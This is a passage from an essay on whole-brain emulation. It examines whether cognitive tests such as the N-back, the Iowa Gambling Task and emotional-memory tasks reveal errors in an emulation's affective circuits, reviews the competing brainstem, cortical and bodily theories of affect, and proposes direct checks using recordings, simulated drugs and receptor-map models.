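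The evidence from patients with Parkinson's disease is also mixed. *Dopamine Treatment and Cognitive Functioning in Individuals with Parkinson's Disease* reports that studies of drugs that stimulate the dopamine system have found both better and worse cognition. *Compensatory neural mechanisms* reports that scans of patients without cognitive impairment showed less activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex when they were on their medication than when they were off it. Their dopamine was changing enough to alter cortical activity, although doctors would have called their cognition normal.

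The COMT variant that Linssen and Koene cite is a limited guide. They note that each gene linked to intelligence accounts for only a tiny share of the differences in intelligence between people. *Antipsychotic medications and cognitive functioning in bipolar disorder* adds that the variant's effect may depend on circumstances. Oestradiol and a heavier memory load may both strengthen dopamine signalling, which could help people with the more active form of the enzyme, who have less prefrontal dopamine, and harm people with the less active form. An emulation with the wrong form might match the original on an easy N-back and do worse on a hard one.

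### Noradrenaline and attention

Noradrenaline's effect on control also follows an inverted U. At moderate levels it acts mainly on one class of receptor in the prefrontal cortex, which helps a person hold on to a goal and ignore distractions. At the high levels of severe stress it also acts on a second, less sensitive class, and control gets worse. Stress also raises dopamine. According to *Neuromodulation of prefrontal cortex cognitive function in primates*, too much stimulation of dopamine D1 receptors can quieten a monkey's prefrontal cortex and block new input to it, so the animal keeps repeating an old response.

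The locus coeruleus, which supplies most of the brain's noradrenaline, fires in short bursts when something important happens and at a slower background rate the rest of the time. If the background rate is too low, people become drowsy, and if it's too high, they become jumpy and distractible. An emulation with either fault should struggle with a long, dull attention test and with adding numbers continuously as it hears them, as the Paced Auditory Serial Addition Test in Linssen and Koene's battery requires.

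In this case, a standard test does provide evidence about an affective system, since the same nucleus also helps to produce alarm. But that evidence covers only the nucleus's output and the cortical receptors. The amygdala has its own noradrenaline receptors, and a modeller could assign the wrong ones without affecting the emulation's performance on an addition test. Some memory tests don't need noradrenaline at all, as the hidden-platform test in mice showed.

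### Remembering what was upsetting

People remember emotional events better than neutral ones. The usual explanation is that the adrenal glands release adrenaline and cortisol in response to an arousing event. Adrenaline doesn't easily enter the brain, but it excites the vagus nerve, which runs from the organs to the brainstem. From there the signal reaches the locus coeruleus, which releases noradrenaline in the basolateral amygdala. Cortisol adds to the effect. Over the next hours, the amygdala strengthens storage of the memory in the hippocampus and the cortex.

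A task that measures this advantage would use several systems that a connectome leaves out. In 1995 Larry Cahill's group reported that a patient with S.M.'s disease remembered the neutral parts of an illustrated story normally but, unlike healthy people, did not remember the upsetting part any better. Drugs that block some noradrenaline receptors have reduced the advantage in some experiments with healthy volunteers. Memory for neutral material serves as a control, because a fault in the hippocampus would lower both scores, whereas a fault in the arousal systems would mainly lower the emotional one.

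However, the test needs many pictures. Suppose that the original recalls 50 per cent of neutral pictures and 65 per cent of upsetting ones, and that an emulation recalls 50 per cent of both. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, a tester would need to show the original and the emulation about 170 upsetting pictures each. If the emulation kept half of the original's advantage for upsetting pictures, the number would rise to about 660. It is therefore feasible to detect a complete loss of the effect, but much harder to detect a partial one. As in the toy model, the score also depends on a product, here the strength of arousal times the strength of its effect on storage. Strong arousal with a weak effect gives the same recall as weak arousal with a strong effect, so an emulation could feel far more distress than the original at the pictures and remember just as many.

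Testers also need new material rather than the personal memories in Linssen and Koene's battery. A car crash leaves a vivid memory because of how the original person's amygdala and adrenal glands responded at the time, and the scan copies that strengthened memory. The emulation could therefore recall the crash in detail without a working amygdala.

### The Iowa Gambling Task

Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, can severely impair a person's judgement without affecting their intellect. A patient known as E.V.R. repeatedly made decisions against his own interests and didn't learn from them. Yet in the laboratory he had intact working memory, scored perfectly on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, and solved social problems described to him in words about as well as healthy people. The most famous task for detecting impairments that intelligence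 tests miss is a card game.

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994), in *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex*, designed a game to expose the problem. The player gets a $2,000 loan of play money and turns over 100 cards, choosing each from any of four decks. Each card wins $100 in decks A and B and $50 in decks C and D. Some cards also carry penalties, which total $1,250 for every ten cards in A and B but only $250 in C and D. On average, A and B therefore lose $25 a card, while C and D gain $25. Players don't know these payoffs, and even volunteers with superior memory and IQ couldn't work out the totals when the researchers asked them to keep track aloud.

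The 44 healthy players tried all the decks, favoured A and B for a while, then moved to C and D. E.V.R. and six similar patients kept going back to A and B. The reported statistics imply a gap between the groups of more than three standard deviations. Nine people with damage elsewhere in the brain, several of whom had poor memories, played as well as the healthy group. E.V.R. did no better when retested after a month, the day after that, or six months later, whereas healthy people improved with practice.

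That is a very large difference for a test that takes about an hour, but the researchers chose the patients partly because they already made bad decisions. The difference would probably have been smaller in a random sample of people with ventromedial damage.

Antonio Damasio explained the result with his somatic marker hypothesis, which holds that when someone considers a choice that went badly before, the brain produces a bodily reaction, or a representation of one, that marks the choice as bad. The group looked for these reactions in the skin, which conducts electricity better when a person sweats. *Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes* (1996) compared seven patients with 12 healthy people. In the group's later summary, everyone reacted after winning or losing, but only healthy players also began to react in the five seconds before a risky choice. This would be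 ideal for inferring accurate affective circuits from accurate cognition, because a missing emotional signal would lower the score on a decision task.

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, disputed a later claim by the same group that healthy players make good choices before they know why. They had 20 students play the game and answer detailed questions after the first 20 cards and every ten cards after that. Another 20 students got the original, vaguer questions. Answers to the detailed questions showed that the students nearly always knew enough about the decks to explain their good choices. They reported the right strategy more reliably than they followed it. Explicit knowledge could therefore be enough to play well, without an unconscious bodily signal.

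They also had another explanation for the patients' results. Deck B produces nine straight wins before its first loss, of $1,250, so players must first learn to prefer it and then reverse that preference. The patients may be bad at the reversal. In *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage*, Fellows and Farah (2005) reordered the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start, and their ventromedial patients then played about as well as controls. Sweating before a choice may also not be a sign that the choice is bad. When other researchers changed the game so that the good decks had the more variable payoffs, people sweated more before choosing the good decks and kept choosing them.

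The Iowa group replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 2005). They wrote that the hypothesis is about whether an emotional signal is present, regardless of whether the player's knowledge is conscious. Several patients worked out which decks were bad but still chose them, and didn't sweat beforehand. If sweating came from conscious knowledge, these patients should have sweated. Reversal requires a signal to stop choosing a deck, and the Iowa group thinks that signal is itself emotional.

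Maia and McClelland (2005) answered that the ventromedial cortex connects directly to the striatum, and that these connections could guide a choice without signals from the body. Damage to the part of the striatum that receives them also impairs reversal learning. Signals that control action and signals that produce sweating might therefore leave the ventromedial cortex by different routes, and an injury there would often damage both.

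The evidence in this exchange favors the reversal account of the scores, mainly because reordering the cards removed the deficit. The Iowa group's account still better explains why some patients know what to do but don't do it. Under either account, the original game reveals a fault that card sorting and IQ tests miss, so it belongs in the test battery for an emulation.

How much a good score on the Iowa gambling task reveals about an emulation's affect depends on whether Maia and McClelland or the Iowa group is right. If Maia and McClelland are right, an emulation could play well using its direct route from cortex to striatum, even if the route to the brainstem and hypothalamus, which produces the bodily response, does nothing. A poor score would be ambiguous too, since people with dorsolateral prefrontal damage also play badly, probably because the game requires working memory. Low affect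 can also raise a score, and the Iowa group notes that ventromedial patients make better decisions than healthy people in some tasks. Requiring the emulation to match the original's score would expose this problem, but a team that only wanted good decisions might welcome the higher score.

### Which tasks say most about affective circuits

Working memory, attention, emotional memory and gambling tasks together would catch many errors that a vocabulary test misses. Adding more such tasks could leave few errors undetected, but each task tests only the pathway it uses. As far as anyone knows, none of the four tasks above depends much on the opioids that reduce pain or the receptors that set a person's ordinary mood.

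Engineers can also correct a task score without correcting the cause of the error. An emulation with too little prefrontal dopamine will have poor working memory, and a team could make its N-back score match by strengthening the synapses among its cortical neurons. Its dopamine would still be too low, so its motivation could still be wrong.

The ranking below assumes that the emulation matches the original's own scores and that nobody has tuned it on the tests. The order is a judgement from the evidence so far, and the middle rows could easily swap places.

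| Task | How much a pass says about affective circuits | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for new upsetting and neutral material, a week later | Most | Needs stress hormones, noradrenaline and the amygdala, with neutral memory as a control. Blunted or offsetting errors can still pass |
| Learning that a signal predicts something unpleasant | A good deal | S.M. was very poor at it despite her normal IQ. It doesn't cover threats from inside the body, such as suffocation |
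| Iowa Gambling Task, original card order | A moderate amount | Ventromedial patients with normal intellect fail, but reversal learning may explain why |
| Hard N-back | Some | Too much or too little prefrontal dopamine lowers the score, but two different levels can give the same one |
| Long attention tests and paced addition | Some | Sensitive to noradrenaline and alertness, but not to receptors in the amygdala |
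| Wisconsin Card Sorting | Little | E.V.R. had a perfect score, and excess dopamine may do no harm |
| Peg board, typing | Little | Rules out a gross loss of dopamine in the movement pathway. Bejjani's patient became suicidal with no change in her movement |
| Vocabulary, mazes, visual acuity | Very little | S.M. scored normally on language and perception |
| Personal memories from before the scan | Almost nothing | The original's brain had already stored them, with any emotional boost included |

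## Theories of where affect arises, and what each implies for emulations

Tests of memory, attention and decision-making mostly measure how the cortex processes the signals it receives. How much evidence they provide about affect therefore depends partly on where affect arises, which neuroscientists disagree about. Some place it in the upper brainstem, some in the cortex, and some think it depends on regulating a living body.

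We can compare the theories using two hypothetical faulty emulations of the same woman. The cortex-accurate emulation has an accurate cortex but an inaccurate brainstem and hypothalamus, which still work well enough to keep it awake and passing its tests. The brainstem-accurate emulation has an accurate brainstem and hypothalamus, but its cortex is so badly modelled that it fails most tests of memory and perception.

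### Affect in the upper brainstem

Jaak Panksepp, who studied emotion in animals for decades, thought that all mammals share seven emotional systems below the cortex. *Cross-Species Affective Neuroscience Decoding of the Primal Affective Experiences of Humans* (Panksepp, 2011) calls them SEEKING, RAGE, FEAR, LUST, CARE, PANIC/GRIEF and PLAY, with capitals to distinguish them from the everyday words. In his scheme, these systems generate raw feelings, and learning attaches the feelings to particular things and places. The cortex adds thought, which can prolong a feeling, as in brooding, or dampen it. He doubted that the cortex can generate any affect by itself.

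Panksepp's main evidence comes from electrical stimulation. A current in the right place below the cortex makes an animal attack or flee, and animals will learn to switch some of these currents on and to escape others. The same circuits therefore produce both emotional behaviour and something that works as a reward or punishment. The lowest regions respond to the weakest currents, and Panksepp knows of no consistent evidence that stimulating a small patch of neocortex is strongly rewarding or punishing. People stimulated in the corresponding places report feelings that broadly match the animals' behaviour.

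Alternatively, the current might only send a signal upwards, and the feeling might arise in the cortex. Panksepp calls this a second-best hypothesis because it adds a step that the data don't require. But the low currents are weaker evidence than he suggests. A person can see a flash when only a handful of photons land on the retina, but this doesn't show that visual experience arises in the retina.

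In *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007), the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker argues that the upper brainstem combines information about an animal's surroundings, needs and possible actions to choose what it does next. He thinks this is why animals are conscious, and that the cortex evolved later to supply the system with richer information. He builds on the work of Wilder Penfield and Herbert Jasper, who treated epilepsy by removing large pieces of cortex under local anaesthetic. In the 750 operations they drew on, the patients stayed conscious while surgeons removed the tissue.

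The neuropsychologist Mark Solms explains what feeling is for in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* (2019). He starts from homeostasis, the body's way of keeping quantities such as temperature near a settling point. Moving away from the settling point feels unpleasant, and returning to it feels pleasant. He doesn't think thermostats feel anything, and he points out that people regulate their blood pressure without feeling it. In his view, feeling begins when reflexes are not enough and the animal has to choose what to do in a situation it couldn't predict.

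Solms states his theory in terms of uncertainty, but a simpler formula captures the idea:

v = −d|h − h*| / dt,

where h is the state of the body, h* is the settling point and v is how pleasant the change feels. Suppose that the woman's settling point for temperature is 37 °C, and that a modelling error has given the cortex-accurate emulation a settling point of 39 °C. A hot room warms both bodies from 37 to 38 °C. Her distance from the settling point rises from 0 to 1 degree, so the warmth is unpleasant. The emulation's distance falls from 2 degrees to 1, so the same warmth is pleasant. Nothing in a vocabulary test or an N-back would reveal the error.

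Solms supports his theory by contrasting two kinds of brain damage. Very small injuries in or near the parabrachial nuclei, in the pons of the brainstem, can put a person in a coma, while animals that lose the whole cortex stay awake and pursue goals. But the neuroscientist Christof Koch describes the deep brainstem nuclei as "enablers", which allow the cortex to be conscious without contributing any of the content. The coma evidence fits Koch's view equally well, because losing an enabler would also cause a coma. Solms's argument therefore depends on whether people and animals without a cortex feel anything.

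### Children and animals without a cortex

In hydranencephaly, a stroke or some other injury in the womb destroys most of the cerebral hemispheres, and fluid fills the space. The baby may seem healthy at first, and doctors sometimes miss the condition for months. In 1999 Alan Shewmon and his colleagues reported on four children with this condition and judged all four to be conscious.

Merker joined an internet support group for parents, read more than 26,000 of their emails, and spent a week with five of the families. The children were between ten months and five years old. They smiled, laughed, cried and arched their backs, and they preferred particular toys and tunes. A familiar adult could lead a child from a smile to giggles to great excitement. Some children kicked at hanging trinkets to make a noise and seemed pleased. Some also had absence seizures, in which a person goes blank for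 a few seconds, and their parents could tell when the child was "back". Merker argues that a child without consciousness would have none to lose in such a seizure.

These are informal observations by a sympathetic visitor and devoted parents, without controls or blind scoring. Most of the children also have some cortex left. Merker replies that the surviving tissue is often scarred or disconnected, and that it usually includes visual cortex but rarely auditory cortex. Yet the children generally hear better than they see. This is good evidence that they don't use cortex to hear, but weaker evidence that they don't use it for emotion, because strips of cortex along the midline of the frontal lobes can also survive. Merker's best case against a role for spared cortex in emotion is a girl whom the neurologist Eduard Gamper described in 1926. She had no neural tissue above the thalamus, and her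 thalamus did not work, yet she smiled normally. Spared cortex can't have produced her smile, but we don't know what she felt.

Adults who lose most of the cortex on both sides usually end up in a vegetative state, awake but with no sign of awareness. Merker's explanation is that the injury also disrupts the brainstem, which had been receiving input from the cortex. Panksepp's group asked in *Does any aspect of mind survive brain damage* whether raw feeling might outlast the ability to think in such patients. If Merker is right, the effect of losing the cortex depends on when it is lost. The children's brainstems developed without a normal cortex, while an emulation of an adult would copy a brainstem that had developed with one. So even if affect arises in the brainstem, the brainstem-accurate emulation might resemble the injured adults more than the laughing children.

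Animals without a cortex can be strikingly emotional. In 1928 Philip Bard found that cats without one flew into a rage at mild provocations. *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience* reports that rats without a cortex still find stimulation of the deeper brain rewarding. *Affect before diagnosis* describes a class exercise in which 16 of Panksepp's graduate students watched pairs of rats for half an hour. One rat in each pair had lost its cortex at three days old, and the other had had a sham operation. Twelve students mistook the rat without a cortex for the one that still had it, mostly because it seemed livelier. If all 16 had guessed independently, 12 or more would have been wrong only about 4 per cent of the time. The exercise also shows that watching an animal for half an hour can reveal little about its brain.

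Rats still react to tastes after losing the use of even more of the brain. In 1978 Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren reported that rats still licked their lips at sugar and gaped at bitter quinine after the brainstem had been cut off from everything in front of it. The rats swallowed less when they were full, but they couldn't learn to avoid a taste that had made them ill. The cut also disconnects the hypothalamus and the neighbouring zona incerta, which Merker thinks is important for choosing the next act. So either feeling needs even less of the brain than he supposes, or an animal can make the face that goes with pleasure without feeling any.

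If the brainstem theories are right, the emulation with an accurate cortex has the wrong feelings, however well it scores on cognitive and perceptual tasks. The emulation with an accurate brainstem has roughly the right raw feelings, unless its faulty cortex disrupts its brainstem. Those feelings might be too strong, because the cortex normally restrains them. Comparing the two by task scores would then be misleading, because the emulation with more accurate affect would score lower.

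### Pain without an insula

Some neuroscientists who place feeling in the cortex point to the insula. Bud Craig argued that the front of it underlies all emotional awareness. The case of a man known as Roger is a strong test of that idea. When he was 28, a brain infection destroyed 90 per cent of his insula, 99 per cent of his anterior cingulate cortex and all of his amygdala. He has dense amnesia and can't smell or taste, but his intelligence, language, attention and working memory are largely normal.

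*Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* describes a test in which Roger, then 55, held a hand in circulating water at 0 °C for as long as he could. Over four sessions on separate days, he lasted 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 seconds for 29 healthy men. His pain ratings reached the top of the scale in three sessions and 8.7 out of 10 in the fourth. An expert who scored videos of his face without knowing the water temperature saw signs of pain only when the water was cold. Roger also shouted more than healthy volunteers do.

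The researchers concluded that the missing regions may do more to restrain pain than to create it. The comparison is imperfect because the healthy men were 29 years old on average, and Roger's brain had decades to reorganise. He also still has much of his cortex, including the areas that register touch. The researchers tried to scan his brain to see which regions were active during pain, but he couldn't keep still.

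*The "Id" Knows More than the "Ego" Admits* describes another patient who lost the insula on both sides and still had a lively sense of self. When asked to suppose that his mind was somebody else's, he wanted to know when the transplant had happened. The paper concedes that this case refutes only the theory that feeling depends on the insula, not every cortical theory. The title of a study of Roger by Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues (2012), *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage*, suggests that self-awareness can also survive such damage.

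Roger's case bears on transfer whichever theory is right. An emulation with his damage would fail any test that required it to form new memories, but it could score normally on tests of vocabulary and attention and on the N-back while cold water hurt it far more than it should.

### Affect in the cortex

Joseph LeDoux, known for studying how rats learn to respond to threats, thinks people have misread such experiments, including his own. In *As soon as there was life, there was danger* (2022), he argues that humans inherited a defensive survival circuit from other mammals, not a fear circuit. The survival circuit detects danger and sets off freezing, flight and changes in the body. In his view, cognitive circuits in the cortex produce fear itself.

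LeDoux and Brown (2017), in *A higher-order theory of emotional consciousness*, describe how the cortex might produce conscious emotions. On this theory, a mental state becomes conscious when the brain forms a further representation of it. They propose that a network in the cortex represents activity elsewhere in the brain and produces the experiences of both seeing a chair and being afraid. The experiences differ because the network receives different inputs. *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human*, a review of LeDoux's latest book, reports that he now ties consciousness to sustained activity in a mental model held in working memory.

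LeDoux would presumably attribute the children's laughter, the cats' rage and the rats' licking to survival circuits, and would not take them as proof of feeling. According to *The hatching of consciousness*, he regards verbal report as the best evidence of experience and thinks the brain can do a great deal unconsciously. None of the children or animals could give such a report. The people who reported feelings when surgeons stimulated deep regions all had a cortex, and so does Roger. S.M.'s panic without an amygdala also fits LeDoux's view, because she had a cortex with which to feel the alarm. LeDoux (2015) adds that studying reactions separately from feelings was never meant to deny that animals feel.

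*The Affective Core of the Self*, a commentary sympathetic to Panksepp, says LeDoux and Brown go too far in requiring an abstract idea of oneself before an experience counts as an emotion. That objection seems fair for raw pain. A child who cries during an operation may have no idea of herself as a person in pain, and it would be rash to conclude that nothing hurts. In a commentary published with Merker's article, Francisco Aboitiz and colleagues take a middle position. They grant the midbrain a "preattentive" kind of consciousness tied to alertness and shifts of attention, but think anything longer-lasting and richer needs the forebrain.

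Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion also gives concepts a central role. *Using the theory of constructed emotion* explains that she separates core affect, which is how pleasant and how aroused one feels, from specific emotions such as anger. On her view, an emotion is the brain's best guess about what its bodily signals mean, given past experience and the social setting. The brain might interpret a pounding heart as dread before an exam but as excitement before a party. Barrett's supporters point out that decades of brain scans, measurements of faces and recordings of the body have not found a pattern that reliably identifies each emotion, although some researchers dispute this.

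*Putting Emotional Memories in Context* lists the ingredients of emotion as sensations from outside, affective sensations from inside and knowledge of emotion concepts. A child with hydranencephaly probably lacks most of these concepts, so on Barrett's theory she could feel good or bad without feeling anything as specific as jealousy. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* objects that Barrett's theory neglects rewards and punishers. It defends Edmund Rolls's view that emotions are states produced by rewards and punishers, which set the goals of action.

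If LeDoux and Brown are right, the cortex-accurate emulation has the machinery for feeling but gets the wrong inputs from its brainstem. If the brainstem signalled a threat when there was none, the cortex would represent that signal faithfully, and the emulation would be afraid. The brainstem-accurate emulation would flinch, sweat and cry out at the right moments, but would perhaps feel little. On Barrett's theory, the cortex-accurate emulation would apply the woman's own concepts to faulty bodily signals, and might interpret the effects of a modelling error as anxiety about work. The brainstem-accurate one would have roughly the right core affect but couldn't sort it into her usual emotions.

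### Living bodies and the functionalist reply

The neurologist Antonio Damasio thinks that feelings register the state of the body. As Solms summarises the theory, pleasant feelings track improving chances of survival and reproduction, and unpleasant ones track worsening chances. Damasio first emphasised the cortex and later placed the source of feeling in the brainstem. *Active interoceptive inference and the emotional brain* (Seth and Friston, 2016) describes emotion as part of how the brain predicts and controls the body's internal state. Seth has since argued that consciousness may depend on being alive.

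On theories like these, an emulation without a simulated body would lack a normal source of affect even if every neuron were emulated accurately. It is harder to say whether a simulated body would be enough. Its temperature and blood sugar could rise and fall as the woman's did, but the program would keep running if they reached fatal values, unless someone had written it to stop.

In *Everything and More* (2022), the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum notes that an emulation could be conscious under higher-order theories and under the global workspace theory, on which a state is conscious if it is available to many mental processes at once. Both kinds of theory define consciousness by what a state does, and software could do the same. The biological theory, which he attributes mainly to the philosopher Ned Block, holds that consciousness depends on the specific machinery of neurons, including how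 they convert electrical signals into chemical ones and back.

Block's best-known argument uses an experiment in which people briefly see three rows of four letters. If a cue then points to one row, they can name three or four of its letters, whichever row it is. Without a cue, they can name only three or four of the twelve. Block concludes that people experience more letters than they can report, so experience must be more than availability for report. Other researchers interpret the result differently. Mandelbaum claims only that the biological theory has not been ruled out.

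His own argument is that a connectome leaves out modulators and hormones, and that without them an upload might be a "sickly sloth" where the original was full of energy. He concludes that uploads would lack the emotions and feelings of everyday life. That is plausible for an upload made only from a wiring diagram, but it does not follow for one that also models receptors and hormones, unless the biological theory is true.

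Functionalists reply that a system with the right organisation can feel, whatever it is made of. David Chalmers, who doubts that functions can explain why feeling exists at all, gave the best-known argument for this view in 1995. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace the neurons of a woman in pain one at a time with silicon parts that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did, so her behaviour and reports never change. If feeling needed living cells, her pain would fade or vanish during the replacement, yet she would still sincerely say, with her mind otherwise clear, that it hurt as much as ever. Chalmers finds that hard to believe. A biological theorist can answer that people might be wrong about their own feelings in such an extreme case.

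Chalmers's argument assumes that each silicon part responds to serotonin, opioids and everything else that matters as the original cell did. Mandelbaum uses "subneural functionalism" for the view that the relevant functions lie below the level of whole neurons, and warns that emulation could be far harder if this view is true. If Chalmers is right, an emulation with accurate affective circuits probably feels what the original felt. But he gives no reason to think that an emulation with good test scores has accurate affective circuits.

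Mandelbaum also suspects that wanting something involves feeling a certain way, and that an upload without desires would do nothing. He doesn't discuss what this implies for transfer, but if he is right, an emulation that works through hours of difficult tests must have some feeling. If it turns out to have none, then motivation doesn't need feeling. Completing the tests would at most rule out a complete absence of affect, because a person can finish them while miserable, bored or in pain.

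If the biological theory is true, neither imaginary emulation feels anything, so excess pain would not be a worry. Transfer could still hold, because it concerns the affective circuits and not the feeling, but even a perfect copy of the woman's pain system would produce no pain.

### Why an accurate cortex is not enough

Of these theories, the higher-order theory makes it most plausible that accuracy in cognition carries over to affect. If the same cortical network produces thoughts and feelings, and relies on working memory to do so, then tests of attention and working memory also test much of what feeling depends on. *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human* raises the question of why, on LeDoux's account, consciousness is more than another form of cognition. If it isn't, accuracy is even more likely to carry over.

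But even this theory leaves a large gap. In the toy model of pain and performance, the affective state a was k·s, the brain's responsiveness times the aversive input. A brainstem theorist can treat a as the feeling itself. On a higher-order theory, what the person feels is closer to

F = c·a = c·k·s,

where c is how strongly the cortex represents the affective state. Good scores are evidence that c is about right. If k is three times too large because the brainstem lacks a mechanism that restrains pain, F is three times too large as well. *Piecing together the puzzle of emotional consciousness* describes the cognitive theories as holding that subcortical circuits are not sufficient for felt emotion, which is compatible with those circuits shaping it. S.M. had a cortex good enough for normal test scores, and she still felt almost no fear of snakes.

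Theories that stress bodily signals make the dependence even clearer. On the kind of account that Seth and Friston give, the brain combines what it expects with what it senses, roughly as follows:

estimate = expected + w × (sensed − expected).

The weight w is larger when the brain treats the signal as reliable, and Seth and Friston link this weighting to neuromodulators. If the woman's brain expects a heart rate of 70 and senses 100, it estimates 76 when w is 0.2 and 94 when w is 0.8. With the higher estimate, she may feel that something is badly wrong. An emulation could have the right expectations, heart and cortical wiring and still be prone to alarm because its noradrenaline system set w too high. Barrett's theory leaves an emulation open to the same error, since it puts the brain's regulation of the body at the centre of emotion.

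| Theory | Accurate cortex, inaccurate brainstem | Accurate brainstem, inaccurate cortex | Support that good task scores give to transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper brainstem (Panksepp, Merker, Solms) | Wrong feelings | Roughly right raw feelings, perhaps too strong | Very little |
| Higher-order (LeDoux and Brown) | Normal capacity to feel, wrong inputs | Right reactions, little or distorted feeling | The most, but it leaves the inputs untested |
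| Constructed emotion (Barrett) | Right concepts, wrong bodily signals | Roughly right core affect, wrong specific emotions | Some, mainly for concepts |
| Bodily regulation (Damasio, Seth and Friston) | Wrong feelings if the brainstem misreads or misregulates the body | Closer to right, if the body model is good | Little |
| Biological (Block, as Mandelbaum presents it) | No feeling | No feeling | None for feeling, though the circuits could still be accurate |

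No experiment so far has decided between the brainstem and cortical theories, because they disagree about whether a reaction without a report is evidence of feeling. Doctors still have to decide how to treat children with hydranencephaly, and Merker writes that they are often surprised when parents ask them to give a crying child pain relief during a procedure. A doctor who withholds it because of the cortical theory lets the child suffer if the theory is wrong, whereas giving the drug needlessly usually does much less harm. A team that checks only its emulation's cortex similarly risks letting the emulation suffer.

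## Tests that would check affective circuits directly

A team worried about its emulation's brainstem could test it directly. The team could compare activity in the affective circuits with recordings from living brains, give the emulation drugs that act on those circuits, delete one chemical system at a time, or change the signals that reach the brain from the body. The cognitive battery includes almost none of these tests. Engineers can read any variable in an emulation at any moment, so the hard part is finding biological measurements for comparison.

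### Recordings from the deep nuclei

The recordings should be held out, meaning nobody used them to build or tune the model. Decades ago, physiologists made useful recordings from single cells in two of the smallest nuclei, the locus coeruleus and the raphe nuclei, in cats and rats. Most of the cells they took to be noradrenaline or serotonin neurons fired steadily when the animal was awake, more slowly in slow-wave sleep and hardly at all in REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams.

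An emulation should show the same pattern over a simulated night. If its locus coeruleus kept firing through REM sleep, the circuits that control alertness would be faulty, and probably those that control alarm too. A correct pattern would mean that the nucleus receives roughly the right input, but the noradrenaline receptors elsewhere in the brain could still be wrong.

Testers could repeat the amygdala experiments of Corder and colleagues and the hypothalamus experiments of Nair and colleagues on an emulated mouse. A pinprick should activate a similar share of amygdala neurons as in a real mouse, and the aggressive state should last as long after an intruder leaves. If the state fades much too fast, the modeller has probably left out a slow chemical signal.

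Moods last much longer than that. Zanichelli and colleagues report that recordings of neural activity usually last minutes to hours, often with the animal's head held still, and that even the longest are at least 100 to 1,000 times shorter than a lifetime. Short recordings are a problem because a slow signal gives few independent samples. If its fluctuations last for a time τ, a recording of length T contains only about

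n = T / 2τ

of them. For a state with a τ of 20 minutes, an hour of recording gives 1.5 samples and a day gives 36. With one hour of raphe activity, a tester could check how the cells respond to a noise but not whether their background level is right.

Hardly any recordings of single cells exist from the human raphe nuclei or locus coeruleus, so the test for a person would have to be indirect. Engineers could record from these nuclei in a mouse for days, scan the same mouse, and emulate it with the method they meant to use on people. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend collecting activity, wiring and molecular data from the same individuals. A pass would show that the method can emulate these nuclei accurately in mice, but not that it had done so in a particular person.

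### Giving the emulation a drug

An emulation can match its original at rest but respond wrongly when something changes. In the earlier inverted-U example, a person and an emulation with different dopamine levels had the same memory score until a drug made their scores differ.

Simulated drugs are easy to program. A simulated opioid such as morphine activates the modelled opioid receptors, and simulated naloxone blocks them. A simulated SSRI, the most common type of antidepressant, slows the removal of serotonin from the fluid between cells. Testers would compare each drug's effect on the emulation with its effect on a living brain.

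Ketamine should suppress an emulated mouse's slow squint but not its blink, as it did in the experiments of Kauvar and colleagues. An SSRI raises serotonin within hours but usually takes weeks to relieve depression, so a depressed emulation that improved the same day would probably lack the slow adaptation that occurs in a real brain. Injected DMT, a psychedelic that acts on serotonin receptors, takes effect within a minute and lasts only 15 to 30 minutes, according to *Network control energy reductions under DMT relate to serotonin receptors*. One brain scan can therefore record its onset, peak and decline, and testers can compare all three with the emulation's response.

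Receptor blockers help show which receptor produces a drug's effects. *Changes in global and thalamic brain connectivity in LSD-induced altered states* compared LSD, a placebo, and LSD combined with ketanserin, which blocks the serotonin 2A receptor. It attributes both the subjective effects of LSD and its effects on brain connectivity to that receptor. An emulation that still hallucinated when given simulated LSD and ketanserin together would be producing the hallucinations through the wrong receptor.

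Scientific Frontline's *Neurobiologists Hack Brain Circuits Tied to Placebo Pain Relief* (2026) describes a light-activated form of naloxone that lets researchers choose where and when to block opioid receptors. They found that pain relief from both morphine and placebos depends on opioid signalling in one part of the periaqueductal grey. Engineers could block the same receptors in an emulation. If the emulation still reported relief from a placebo, either the relief would come from some other circuit or the emulation would be reporting relief out of habit without feeling any.

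### Brain models with receptor maps

Deco, Cruzat and colleagues (2018), in *Whole-Brain Multimodal Neuroimaging Model Using Serotonin Receptor Maps Explains Non-linear Functional Effects*, tried a drug challenge on a coarse model of the human brain. Their model has 90 regions, each a population of excitatory and inhibitory neurons, joined according to the nerve fibres that brain scans reveal. PET scans of 210 people, which use a radioactive tracer to locate receptors, supplied a map of the serotonin 2A receptor. In simplified form, LSD multiplies the responsiveness of region i by

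M_i = 1 + s·R_i,

where R_i is the density of the receptor in that region and s is one number for the whole brain.

The researchers first set s to zero and adjusted the overall connection strength until the model matched scans of volunteers on a placebo. They then kept that strength fixed and varied s to match the same volunteers' scans on LSD. They judged the match by how the correlations between regions shifted during a scan. For each value of s, they measured the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of these shifts in the model and in the volunteers. The gap was smallest when s was about 0.2. Raising s made the match to the placebo scans steadily worse, as one would hope.

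Several controls support the result. The fit became significantly worse when Deco and colleagues shuffled the 90 receptor values among the regions, when they gave every region the same value, and when they used maps of other serotonin receptors. A model fitted to half of the participants did equally well on the other half. But *From neurotransmitters to networks* notes that the map of another receptor, 5-HT1A, did nearly as well as the right one.

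Passing this kind of test is evidence that the model's serotonin receptors are in roughly the right places, but it isn't evidence about mood. In the main analysis, the volunteers listened to music because LSD makes music more moving, but no variable in the model represents being moved. The model's 90 regions include the amygdala but not the hypothalamus or the raphe nuclei. Deco and colleagues also chose s to fit the LSD scans. In a strict test of an emulation, researchers would calculate the drug's strength from its dose and chemistry before looking at any scans.

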